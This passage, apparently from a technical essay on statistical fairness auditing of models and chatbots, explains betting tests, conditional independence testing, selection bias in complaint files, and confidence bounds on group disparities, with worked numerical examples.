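Bharti and colleagues prove that multiplying shortens the expected time to rejection when many streams provide evidence, and they construct a test that balances the two rules. With either rule, a rejection means only that something is wrong in at least one group.

The auditor can also average over several classifiers on the same data by dividing the starting capital among them and rejecting when the total reaches 20. The auditor can even replace a classifier halfway through a game, since the new one is used to bet only on people whose results nobody has seen. But the auditor cannot play ten games with a capital of 1 each and report only the best one.

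A written plan makes these rules enforceable. It should list the outputs, attributes, exclusions and masking rules, the classifier or the method for choosing it, and the planned looks. Pocock advises that trials with several outcomes use one as the primary measure and the others as informal checks, and audits should do the same. A plan also guards against the opposite abuse, in which someone who wants the model to pass keeps trying weak classifiers and reports the highest p-value.

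### A fair model and a file of complaints

Correcting for repeated or tuned tests doesn't help if the records are a biased selection. For example, suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and declines 30% from each. The auditor's file contains a random 5% of the approvals and every complaint from a declined applicant. Among declined applicants, 10% complain in the first group and 20% in the second.

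| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 700 |
| Declined | 300 | 300 |
| Approvals in the file | 35 | 35 |
| Declined applicants in the file | 30 | 60 |
| Share declined, all applicants | 30% | 30% |
| Share declined, in the file | 46% | 63% |

Comparing the two shares in the file gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the auditor would flag a fair model. The arithmetic is correct, because decision and group are dependent among the 160 people in the file, but that dependence comes from who complained. A larger file makes the problem worse, since with ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the p-value would be below one in a billion.

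Not every unrepresentative file causes this problem. Let r(o, a) be the probability that a person with output o and attribute a enters the file. If outputs and attribute are independent among all applicants, the distribution in the file is proportional to

p(o) p(a) r(o, a)

Selection preserves independence if r(o, a) is the product of a factor that depends only on the output and a factor that depends only on the attribute. A file with too many declined applicants is therefore harmless if they are overrepresented by the same factor in both groups. So is a file with too many people from one group, if that factor is the same for approved and declined applicants. In the example, approved applicants from the two groups are equally likely to enter the file, but declined applicants from the second group are twice as likely to enter as those from the first, so r(o, a) cannot be written as such a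 product.

Complaints can still be useful evidence if the auditor analyzes them as complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the population. In the example, the second group makes up half the applicants but files 60 of the 90 complaints, 1.33 times as many as its share of applicants would predict.

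To conclude anything about harm, the auditor has to limit how much more readily this group complains. If a group is overrepresented by a factor β, and its ratio of reports to harmful events is at most b times the average, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. In the second group, 20% of declined applicants complain, compared with 15% overall, so b is 1.33, the same as β. The lower bound on the group's relative risk is therefore 1, which gives no reason to think the lender treats it worse. An auditor who wrongly assumed equal complaint rates would have concluded that the group's risk was at least a third above average.

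Dai and colleagues tested the method on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination and tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex. They required at least twofold overrepresentation and accepted a 10% false alarm rate. Their betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most affected. The database relies partly on voluntary reports, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about how often each group reports.

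### When known sampling probabilities help

An auditor who knows each record's chance of entering the file can correct the selection in the complaints example by discarding some records at random. Approvals had the lowest chance of entering, 5%, so the auditor keeps all of them. The auditor keeps a random half of the first group's complaints, which entered with probability 10%, and a random quarter of the second group's, which entered with probability 20%. On average, this leaves 35 approved and 15 declined applicants in each group, a decline share of 30%. The remaining records are equivalent to a random 5% sample, so any classifier test works on them, but the auditor has discarded 60 of the 160 records.

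Chugg and colleagues keep every record and use weights instead. Their betting test takes one person from each group at a time and multiplies the capital by 1 plus the stake times the difference in outputs. If the sampling is uneven, they weight each person's output by ω = ρ/π, where ρ is how common the person's characteristics are in the group and π is how common they are under the sampling rule. The weighted outputs then have the correct group averages. The sampling rule can differ between groups and change over time, as long as the auditor knows it before each draw.

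Large weights slow the test because the auditor has to shrink the bets so that a single loss cannot wipe out the capital. Chugg and colleagues' bound on the expected time grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. In an experiment with insurance data, they sampled people from four US regions at different rates. The test took longer than with uniform sampling but kept its false alarm rate.

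Complaint files rarely meet the conditions for this repair. Nobody knows in advance how likely a declined applicant is to complain, and some may have no chance of appearing in the file, so no weight can represent them. When the weights are only estimates, Chugg and colleagues require limits on their error and make the bets more cautious. If every estimate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.25 times the true value, the cautious bets make money only when one group's rate is more than 1.25/0.8 = 1.56 times the other's, even if the estimates are perfect. If one group's decline rate were 30%, the test could detect a higher rate in the other group only if it were above 47%.

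### Choosing queries as the results come in

An auditor who can query a model directly may want to follow up suspicious answers instead of working through a fixed list. This produces an extremely selective sample, but the auditor controls the selection. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how to audit adaptively with valid error control when testing whether a system performs badly for some kind of input.

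Zhou and colleagues set up two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the model's average performance reaches a target in every subgroup that makes up at least a set share of inputs, such as 5%. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually settle on a subgroup below the target. Rejecting the first means that the model has a failure, and rejecting the second means that it has passed this audit. The auditor sets a minimum number of queries before starting. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second hypothesis before that minimum, since the search might still succeed.

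The simplest version uses a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose the target is 83% correct answers and the auditor bets that a subgroup gets only 60%. Each wrong answer multiplies the capital by 0.40/0.17, or 2.35, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.83, or 0.72. Four wrong answers in a row are enough to bring the capital above 20. The auditor can choose each query based on the previous answers, because no choice of subgroup gives a favorable bet if the model meets the target in every subgroup.

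Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language model that extracted information about patients' social circumstances from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive search concentrated on the weak categories without prior information about which they were. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the model failed needed only 15 to 25 answers.

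Adaptive queries cannot measure average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases. The reliability of a pass also depends on how well the auditor searched. In the simulations, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed models that had real failures.

The same idea extends to independence. The auditor chooses any request, sends it under two new names that suggest different groups, and bets that the classifier will match each answer to the right name. If the suggested group makes no difference, the two answers are exchangeable whatever the request, so the bet is fair. The names must be new each time because answers to a reused name are clustered. A rejection shows that the names affect the answers to some of the chosen requests, but not how large the effect is for ordinary users.

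### Samples from the audited company

A company that chooses which records an auditor sees can hide a disparity, whatever test the auditor uses. Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems with the source of the data.

The best safeguard is for the auditor to draw the records at random from the complete log. The auditor should generate the random numbers only after the company has frozen the log, for example by depositing a copy with a third party. The auditor also has to check that the log is complete. To do this, the auditor can compare monthly totals with independent figures, such as payments or application receipts, and check that a sample of known applicants all appear in the log. If the company refuses access to the log, the report should say that the result applies only to the records supplied.

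Random selection remains useful even against a company that wants to mislead the auditor. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, report an earlier proof that, for sufficiently flexible models, no strategy for choosing audit cases beats uniform random sampling. They also show that larger audits reduce how much a company can change a model's behavior after certification, but some change remains possible. Auditors therefore need to follow up by checking the live system on cases the company cannot predict.

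### When the model changes

Companies also update models for ordinary reasons, and an audit of one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. Freezing the model would solve this but could prevent useful improvements. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead examines which updates leave the audited property unchanged. The company tells the auditor what kinds of models it may switch to. The auditor uses a random sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the gap in approval rates and look for permitted models with the same gap.

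The auditor must find one such model in the weaker form of this audit and all of them in the stronger form. Ajarra and Basu prove that both are possible for any finite list of candidate models, but not for every infinite class. Their guarantee concerns the size of the gap, so an update that keeps a gap of 10 percentage points also keeps the unfairness. It also covers only yes/no decisions, and an update could leave approval rates unchanged but still change the spread of scores or the wording of answers.

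After a model is updated, the auditor has to test its new outputs, and a betting test can simply continue. Its hypothesis becomes that outputs have been independent of the attribute under every version so far. Chugg and colleagues simulated an update by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test detected the change and kept its false alarm rate within the set limit. Permutation tests with halved significance levels sometimes exceeded their limit, because records from before and after a change are not exchangeable.

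A rejection in a continuous game doesn't show which version caused it. The auditor can reserve a share of the starting capital for each version, a simple form of the method Zhou and colleagues use to detect failures that emerge late. With 12 planned versions, each gets 1/12, and the auditor rejects when the total reaches 20. If a bias begins in the last version, that version's share may have to grow by a factor of up to 240 instead of 20, which takes less than twice as long because the capital grows exponentially.

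## Separating legitimate differences from unequal treatment

Suppose a model approves 80% of applicants to one team and 20% of applicants to another, whatever their sex. The first team receives applications from 700 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women.

| | First team | Second team | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 560 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 620 of 1,000 |
| Women approved | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 380 of 1,000 |

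Overall, the model approves 62% of men and 38% of women, so its decisions depend on sex. The gap is more than ten standard errors, so any reasonable test would reject independence. Yet within each team, men and women have the same chance of approval.

A legitimate factor (C) is one that the auditor accepts as a reason for different decisions, such as the choice of team. The output O is independent of the attribute A given C when P(O in S | A = a, C = c) = P(O in S | C = c) for every set of outputs S, group a and value c. This means that among people with the same legitimate factors, the output doesn't help predict the group. Equalized odds is the case where C is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid.

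A model can also pass the ordinary test and fail the conditional one. Suppose the model approves 70% of men and 90% of women in the first team, and 20% of men and 40% of women in the second. With the same applicants as before, it approves 55% of each sex overall, even though the approval rate for women is 20 points higher in both teams.

### Shuffling among people with the same factors

Ordinary shuffling makes the wrong comparison here. If the auditor shuffles sex across all 2,000 applicants, each team becomes about half male, and both sexes have an approval rate of about 50%. The observed gap of 24 points then looks too large to be due to chance, even though the model ignores sex.

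To fix this, the auditor shuffles sex separately within each team. The first team then always has 700 men and 300 women, so the shuffled data also show a gap of about 24 points, and the real gap no longer stands out. In general, the auditor shuffles attributes only among people with exactly the same legitimate factors, both to make the training pairs and to calculate the p-value. The rest of the classifier test stays the same.

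If outputs and attribute are independent given C, every arrangement within the groups is equally likely, so the test is exact at any sample size. The classifier needs C as an input because the model may favor men in one team and women in the other.

Groups with only one person or only one sex contribute nothing to the test. Ten yes/no factors define 1,024 groups, so 2,000 held-out people would leave about two in each. Equalized odds with a yes/no outcome is much easier to test because there are only two groups. If the outcome is an amount, such as the sum repaid, exact matches become rare. Lai and Guan note that methods that redraw the attribute given the outcome depend on accurate draws, and that auditors can hardly verify their accuracy in real applications.

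### Why continuous factors break the guarantee

When C is continuous, like an exact income, no two people share a value, so shuffling within exact groups is impossible. No test can fully solve this problem. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution with a continuous C, it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20.

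The proof works by hiding one variable in the late digits of another. Imagine a lender that favors men at every income level. Now change each applicant's income by less than a billionth of a dollar, so that some distant decimal digit is odd for men and even for women. The two datasets are nearly identical, so a test will reject about equally often on both. But in the altered data you can tell the applicant's sex from the exact income, so knowing the sex adds nothing once you know the income. Approval is therefore independent of sex given income, and any rejection is a false alarm. If a test limits false alarms to 5%, it will detect the lender's bias in the original data at most about 5% of the time.

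An auditor may reasonably assume that real incomes don't encode hidden information in their decimals, but this is an assumption about the distribution, and the theorem shows that the auditor has to make one. This holds even if the outputs are yes/no decisions, because only C has to be continuous.

Many practical tests offer a weaker guarantee, that the false alarm rate for each distribution eventually settles at 5% or below as the sample grows, though no single sample size is enough for every distribution. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) settled an open question by showing that no test of this kind can detect every dependence. For any such test, there are dependent distributions that it flags barely more than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Some tests with this guarantee can still, in the long run, always detect dependence above a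 chosen size.

The distribution-free guarantee of the earlier sections therefore holds only when the audit tests independence without legitimate factors, or when those factors divide the cases into exact groups. For continuous factors, the auditor has to assume something about how outputs or attributes vary with C, and should state that assumption next to the p-value.

### Comparing people with similar factors

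The simplest assumption is that people with similar incomes are about equally likely to receive each output and to belong to each group. The auditor can then bin people by income (C) and shuffle their protected attributes within each bin, as *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* proposes.

Wide bins cause false alarms. Suppose a lender considers only income. Within one income bin, it approves 60% of applicants in the upper half and 40% in the lower half. Of the men in the bin, 60% are in the upper half, compared with 40% of the women. The lender therefore approves 52% of the men and 48% of the women, even though it ignores sex. With 500 men and 500 women in the bin, a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject independence about 24% of the time. With 5,000 of each, it would do so about 98% of the time, so the bins have to get narrower as the sample grows.

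The false gap of 0.04 is the product of two differences. The approval rate differs by 0.2 between the halves of the band, and the share of people who fall in the upper half differs by 0.2 between the sexes. If either difference were zero, there would be no false gap. Halving the width of the band roughly halves both differences, so the gap falls to about a quarter of its size.

In a 2026 paper also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber use this product to limit the false alarm rate. They let the auditor choose the bins after looking at C, but not at the outputs or attributes. The smallest useful bins are pairs. The auditor sorts people by income, pairs neighbors, and randomly swaps or keeps the attributes within each pair. The false alarm rate then exceeds its nominal level by at most

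4 Σₖ d_O(k) d_A(k)

d_O(k) is the total variation distance between the output distributions at the two incomes in pair k, and d_A(k) is the same distance for the attribute. With 500 pairs and distances of 0.002, a 5% test has a false alarm rate of at most 5.8%. With distances of 0.01, the rate is at most 25%, though it may be much lower.

A trained classifier works well with pairs. For each pair, it can predict which of the two ways of matching outputs with attributes is the real one, and the test counts the correct predictions. Chen, Hore and Barber prove that using pairs reduces power by only a constant factor when the distributions vary smoothly with C.

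Pairing becomes difficult with many factors. If 1,000 people are spread evenly over ten factors, a person's closest neighbor typically differs by a quarter of the range or more on at least one factor. When the attribute has two groups, the auditor can instead pair people on a single number, the probability that someone with their factors belongs to a given group. If outputs are independent of the attribute given C, they are also independent of it given this probability. But the auditor usually has to estimate the probability, and a bad estimate can cause false alarms.

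### When the auditor knows how the attribute was assigned

An auditor who knows the distribution of the protected attribute A given the legitimate factors C can use the conditional randomization test, which doesn't need bins. The test keeps the outputs and C fixed, draws a new A for each person from that distribution, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this gives a p-value in the same way as shuffling, and the p-value is exact for any kind of C.

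With constructed queries, the auditor does know this distribution. If a coin flip decides whether a request gets a man's or a woman's name, the probability of each is one half for every request. C can then be the complete text of the request, and Shah and Peters's theorem doesn't apply. An ordinary independence test is also valid, because the names are unrelated to the requests. But including the request in the classifier's input improves power, because the classifier can then separate the request's effect on the answer from the name's effect.

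With logs, the auditor has to estimate the distribution. Suppose women make up 40% of high-income applicants, but the auditor estimates 45%. If a lender approves all high-income applicants and nobody else, women will make up 40% of its actual approvals but about 45% in the redrawn data. With 1,000 approvals, that difference is about three standard errors, so the auditor would probably accuse the lender of unequal treatment even though it ignored sex.

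*Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (Shaer, Maman and Romano, 2022) gives a sequential version of this test. The auditor draws a dummy attribute for each new person and bets that a model trained on earlier people will predict the output better from the real attribute than from the dummy. If outputs are independent of the attribute given C, the real and dummy attributes are interchangeable, so the bet is fair. This version suits a chatbot audit in which the auditor assigns names at random and wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

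*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) examines why this simple bet often beats one that is optimal in theory. The optimal bet requires the exact probability of each output given A and C. Auditors have to estimate this probability, and estimation error can weaken the test more than ignoring some of the information, as the simple bet does. When the attribute improves predictions only slightly, the growth rate of the capital is roughly proportional to the square of the improvement, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

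Estimated distributions are especially risky in a test without a planned end, because an error too small to notice among 1,000 people can slowly build up capital until the auditor rejects a fair model. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) introduces a test that tolerates such errors better. It lowers each payoff by an amount calculated from earlier data, so that the bets should not be profitable on average under the null hypothesis. In simulations and fairness tasks, it had far fewer false alarms than earlier sequential tests and kept high power. The calculation relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is exact only for an ideal version of the test.

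### Subtracting what the legitimate factors predict

An auditor can also predict both the output and the attribute from C, then check whether the prediction errors, or residuals, are related. The generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters multiplies each person's two residuals and tests whether the average product is zero.

In the first team of the opening example, 70% of applicants are men and the model approves 80% of all applicants. The output residual is 0.2 for an approved applicant and −0.8 for a declined one, and the attribute residual is 0.3 for a man and −0.7 for a woman. In the second team, the output residuals are 0.8 and −0.2, and the attribute residuals are 0.7 and −0.3. The average product of the two residuals is zero in both teams, so the test correctly detects no dependence.

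Running the ordinary classifier test on these residuals would give a false alarm, because each residual reveals the team. Both residuals in a real pair always come from the same team, while those in a shuffled pair often don't, so a classifier can easily tell real pairs from shuffled ones. Shah and Peters warn that residuals can be dependent even when outputs and attribute are independent given C.

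The covariance test requires good predictions of both quantities. The product of their mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of people. With 10,000 people, if each mean squared error is 2% of the corresponding residual variance, the statistic can shift by up to two standard errors, which is enough to make false alarms common. At 0.5%, the shift is at most half a standard error. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) also traces the errors of a related family of kernel tests to inaccurate predictions.

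The test also averages over C, so if the first team favored men by 10 percentage points and the second favored women by 10, the products would cancel. The test by He and Sutherland avoids this by multiplying the residuals by a representation of C, which keeps the teams separate.

### Condor, a test for opaque rankings

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) extends the residual approach to an auditor who has a ranking and the features of the people in it but cannot query the system. Its method, Condor, first measures how similar each pair of people is in legitimate features, in protected attributes and in rank. It then removes the similarity in protected attributes and in rank that the legitimate features explain, and scores the distance correlation between what remains of the two from 0 to 1. To get a p-value, Condor redraws the protected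 attributes 1,000 times from a model of their distribution given the legitimate features, so the test is exact only if that model is correct.

In simulations, Ferrara and colleagues ranked 1,000 artificial people by a mixture of legitimate features and protected attributes. Condor found no dependence when the protected attributes had no weight in the ranking and detected it when they did. A test based on partial distance correlation gave false alarms in nearly every setting. The researchers also built rankings from the COMPAS and Adult datasets. When they replaced the protected attribute with random noise, Condor found no dependence, while partial distance correlation and an established kernel test wrongly reported it.

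Like the covariance test, Condor can miss bias. Its formulas average the remaining association over all values of C, so opposite biases in two teams can cancel. It is also slow for large rankings, because doubling the number of people makes the basic calculation take about eight times as long. Ferrara and colleagues suggest standard approximations to speed it up.

They combine Condor with an ordinary independence test and interpret the two results causally:

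| Independence | Independence given C | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | Not rejected | No influence |
| Rejected | Not rejected | Indirect influence, through legitimate features |
| Rejected | Rejected | Direct influence |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Causally impossible |

The last row holds only if we assume that effects never cancel exactly. In the earlier example with 55% approval for both sexes, sex influences approval both directly and through the choice of team. These two effects cancel overall but not within the teams.

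Concluding that the attribute had a direct influence also requires C to include everything else that the ranking used. If the system used an interview score that is missing from the auditor's file, and the score differs between groups, the conditional test can reject even though the system never used the attribute.

The label "no influence" may only mean that the test lacked power. In the COMPAS experiment, all the methods gave this result when the protected attributes had less than half the weight in the ranking. The researchers call this result correct, but they had deliberately given the attributes some weight, so the tests missed a real but weak influence.

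In a final experiment with five real datasets, most protected attributes showed no influence on the ranking, but race showed a direct influence in the Adult data. The ranking was each dataset's own target variable, so the Adult result concerns recorded incomes, not a model's decisions.

### Which factors are legitimate

No test can determine what belongs in C. In the opening example, the model passes if the auditor includes the applicant's team in C and fails otherwise. Whether the team is a legitimate factor depends on why fewer women applied to the first team. They may have preferred the other team's work, or recruiters may have steered them away.

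Conditioning on a factor shaped by discrimination can hide the effects of that discrimination. Suppose equally skilled men and women apply for a job, but earlier employers underpaid women, so 60% of the men and 40% of the women had a high previous salary. A model that approves 70% of applicants with a high previous salary and 30% of the others will approve 54% of the men and 46% of the women. An audit that compares men and women within each salary group shows no gap. Ferrara describes a similar problem in lending, where a model may maximize profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect historical redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighborhoods.

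The opposite mistake is to leave out a factor the task requires. The auditor may then flag a legitimate gap as unfair, and Ferrara warns that correcting it could make the system less useful.

People who disagree about discrimination in schools or earlier jobs will therefore disagree about C, and more data about the model won't settle the matter. They should find it easier to agree that the auditor should not condition on anything the audited system produced. If the company's software assigned applicants to the two teams, the assignment is one of the outputs to audit.

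Conditioning can even create a dependence. Suppose an employer interviews men readily but only the strongest women. The interviewed women are more skilled on average than the interviewed men. A model that measures skill accurately will give the women higher scores, and an auditor who looks only at interviewed applicants may conclude that the model favors women.

An auditor learns the most by testing several versions of C. They could start with no legitimate factors, then add those that nobody disputes, such as a required license, and finally add everything on the company's list. If the dependence disappears only when previous salary is added, readers can see that the conclusion depends on whether they accept previous salary as a legitimate factor. The auditor has to choose the versions in advance and count them as separate tests.

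### Different reasoning behind equal outputs

Groups can receive equal outputs for different reasons. The Equal Treatment Inspector of Mougan and colleagues tests for this using Shapley values, which measure each feature's contribution to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. It then trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the contributions of the other features. If the classifier's AUC on held-out people is clearly above 0.5, the audited model fails their criterion of equal treatment.

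Equal treatment in this sense implies that predictions are independent of the group. The features' contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, so if they contain no information about the group, neither does the prediction. However, predictions can be independent of the group without equal treatment. In one of the paper's examples, a model adds two features. The first averages 2 and the second −2 in one group, and the averages are swapped in the other. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so a test on outputs finds no difference. But relative to the average of all people, the first feature raises the prediction by about 2 in one group and lowers it by about 2 in the other, so the contributions identify the group almost perfectly.

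Mougan and colleagues also ran simulations with 10,000 artificial people, in which one feature was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the model's target depended on that feature, and stayed near one half when it did not. In the second case, a classifier trained on the features themselves still detected a difference between the groups. On US census data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better than a classifier that saw only the income predictions. Education contributed most to the differences, and weekly working hours contributed less.

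The name "equal treatment" overstates what the method does, because the model in the example applies the same formula to everyone and only the features differ between the groups. The inspector also does not account for legitimate factors. It would flag the model in the opening example because the choice of team contributes differently to men's and women's approvals, even though the model treats men and women within each team alike. Its results are most useful as a list of features to examine.

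The inspector also needs more access than the other tests in this section. To calculate the contributions, the auditor needs each person's features and has to run the model on altered versions of them. An outside auditor who has only a list of chatbot answers and user attributes can't use the inspector. The theory also assumes exact Shapley values, which software usually approximates, and the experiments cover only tabular data.

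## Measuring the size of the dependence and reporting it

Suppose a model selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, with 20,000 people in each. The gap is four standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.00006, yet the second group's selection rate is 0.96 times the first's. Another model selects 7 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from the other. Its ratio of selection rates is only 0.57, but an exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.37. An auditor who ranked the models by p-value would treat the first as the greater concern, although the second may be treating one group far worse.

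The p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the size of the sample. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, repeat Friedman's warning that two samples in practice almost never come from exactly the same distribution. With enough data, a test using a good enough classifier will therefore reject independence however small the difference is. For a vendor with millions of applications, the test is close to certain to reject independence, so it is more useful to measure how large the dependence is.

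An auditor can reasonably measure the dependence of yes/no decisions in several ways. In the first example, the selection rates differ by 2 percentage points, their ratio is 0.96, and the model selects 400 fewer people from the second group. For text outputs, the auditor must decide what to count before calculating such rates. The total variation distance between the groups' output distributions requires no such decision, and the classifier the auditor has already trained gives a lower bound on it.

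### A lower bound from held-out accuracy

A classifier that predicts the group from the output sorts all possible outputs into two sets, those it assigns to group 0 and those it assigns to group 1. Say it is right for a share a₀ of group 0 and a share a₁ of group 1. The outputs it assigns to group 1 then have probability a₁ in group 1 and 1 − a₀ in group 0. The total variation distance is the largest such difference for any set of outputs, so it must be at least as large as the difference for this one:

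distance ≥ a₀ + a₁ − 1

The auditor has only estimates of a₀ and a₁, from m₀ and m₁ held-out people. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error, which for 95% confidence gives

L = a₀ + a₁ − 1 − 1.645 √[a₀(1 − a₀)/m₀ + a₁(1 − a₁)/m₁]

In large samples, L exceeds the true distance at most 5% of the time. This holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, as long as the auditor trained it on data from people other than those whose data are used to compute L.

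For example, an auditor tests a classifier on 1,000 chatbot answers to women and 1,000 to men, and the classifier is right 55% of the time for each sex. The sum a₀ + a₁ − 1 is 0.10, its standard error is 0.022 and the margin is 0.037, so L is 0.063. With 95% confidence, there is some set of answers that one sex receives at least 6.3 percentage points more often than the other. The company would therefore have to change at least 6.3% of one sex's answers to make the two distributions the same.

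The formula assumes two independent samples, which fits direct prediction of the attribute but not the comparison of real and cyclically shifted pairs, because those pairs share outputs and attributes. Accuracy at telling real pairs from shuffled ones also bounds the distance between the joint and product distributions, rather than the distance between the groups. For two groups, the auditor can convert the first distance to the second by dividing it by 2π(1 − π), where π is the smaller group's share.

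A weak classifier makes the bound too low. In the 2026 library audit, the best classifier predicted the sender's sex from Llama's academic answers with 55.8% accuracy. If it did equally well for both sexes, the formula gives a bound of about 8 points. The difference in how often women and men got the greeting "Dear" alone gives 14.5 points. The 14.5 figure is somewhat optimistic because the audit used the same answers to find the word and to measure its frequency, but the classifier clearly missed part of the difference.

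The cut-off can matter as much as the classifier. Michel and Näf simulated two distributions that differed in only 1% of cases, and scored 10,000 observations from each with a random forest. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier did slightly worse than chance, the p-value was 0.65, and the bound was zero. With a cut-off of 0.7, it picked out 75 observations from the contaminated distribution and 13 from the other, and the p-value fell to 0.0009. The formula above then gives a bound of about half a percentage point, while the true distance is just under one. A chatbot that gives a few members of one group a very unusual answer would produce data like these. The auditor can choose the cut-off on the training half, or use Michel and Näf's second estimator, which searches all cut-offs and widens the margin to account for the search.

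The distance also counts every changed answer equally, however harmful, so a friendlier greeting for 18% of women raises it more than a demeaning answer to 1% of them. Somebody has to read the answers to judge harm.

### Why there is no matching upper bound

An upper bound would also be useful, because an auditor could then report that the groups' outputs differ by at most, say, 3 points. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, show why one is hard to get. With equally large groups, the best possible classifier's error rate is one half minus half the distance. The estimate a₀ + a₁ − 1 therefore falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus the best possible one. An upper bound on the distance requires an upper bound on the excess error, and the auditor doesn't know how well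 the best classifier would do.

Tao and colleagues can limit the excess error because they assume a form for the data. If both distributions are Gaussian, for instance, the best classifier uses only the features, their squares and their products, and the estimate approaches the true distance at a known rate. An embedding of 768 numbers has about 296,000 such terms. Their error also shrinks faster when the two distributions are far apart, but in a fairness audit the distributions usually nearly coincide.

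Berrett and colleagues' result about waves in the density of scores implies that no useful upper bound on dependence is possible for continuous outputs without assumptions. If a 95% upper bound needed no assumptions and, with data on 1,000 people, fell below 0.09 in 95% of samples from fair models, an auditor could use it as a test by rejecting independence whenever the bound was 0.09 or more. The test would have a 5% false alarm rate and would detect every dependence with a distance of 0.09 at least 95% of the time, since otherwise the bound would be wrong too often. But with ten million possible wave frequencies, any valid test has at most about 6% power against at least one of them, so no such bound exists.

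Failure to reject therefore can't certify independence, in practice as well as in theory. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained neural networks to turn tweets into lists of numbers for tasks such as predicting sentiment. During training, a second network, the adversary, tried to predict the tweet author's race, sex or age from those numbers, and the first network was trained to prevent this. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, so the numbers seemed to be free of the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the numbers, and it recovered the attribute with accuracy well above chance.

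The adversary's failure showed only that one network, trained in one way, could not predict the attribute. An auditor's classifier can fail in the same way. A company that knows which classifier the auditor uses could train its model until that classifier fails, and the dependence might remain in a form that another classifier would detect. Even if the company does not try to evade the audit, a classifier can miss a real dependence in high-dimensional outputs.

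An auditor who doesn't reject independence can still report a number, as long as it describes the classifier. If accuracy on the 2,000 chatbot answers had been 51%, a₀ + a₁ − 1 would be 0.02, and adding the margin instead of subtracting it would give 0.057. The auditor could then say that this classifier separates the sexes by at most 5.7 points, though better classifiers might separate them further.

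The obstacle disappears when there are only two possible outputs, such as yes and no. The distance between the groups is then the gap in their positive rates, which has an ordinary two-sided confidence interval. The same is true of any other rate or average that the auditor specifies in advance.

### Testing whether a gap is within a tolerance

To clear a model, the auditor has to pick a metric and a tolerance, then reject the hypothesis that the gap is larger than the tolerance. The table applies a tolerance of 5 percentage points to four pairs of groups, using the usual approximate 95% intervals.

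| Selected in each group | p-value for independence | Ratio | Gap in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of 20,000 and 9,600 of 20,000 | 0.00006 | 0.96 | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) | Within tolerance |
| 250 of 500 and 188 of 500 | 0.00008 | 0.75 | 12.4 (6.3 to 18.5) | Over tolerance |
| 7 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 30 (−12 to 72) | Undecided |
| 1,500 of 3,000 and 1,500 of 3,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 (−2.5 to 2.5) | Within tolerance |

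The first two rows have nearly the same p-value but opposite verdicts. In the third row, the auditor needs more data. For example, if a model selects exactly half of each group, the auditor needs about 2,100 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points, and about 13,000 per group for the same chance of showing that it is under 2 points.

With many groups, some intervals will be wrong by chance. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that hold for all groups at once. They define a group's disparity as its average on some metric minus a target, such as the average for everybody, and use the bootstrap:

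1. Calculate the disparity of every group in the audit sample.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculate every disparity.
3. Scale each change for the size of its group, so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record the largest change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded changes stay below.
5. Convert this value into a margin for each group, wider for small groups, and subtract it from the group's disparity to get a lower bound.

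Upper bounds work the same way in the other direction. The auditor certifies a group if the upper bound on its disparity is within the tolerance, and flags it if the lower bound exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but limit only the expected share of flags that are false. In the COMPAS data, they checked 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

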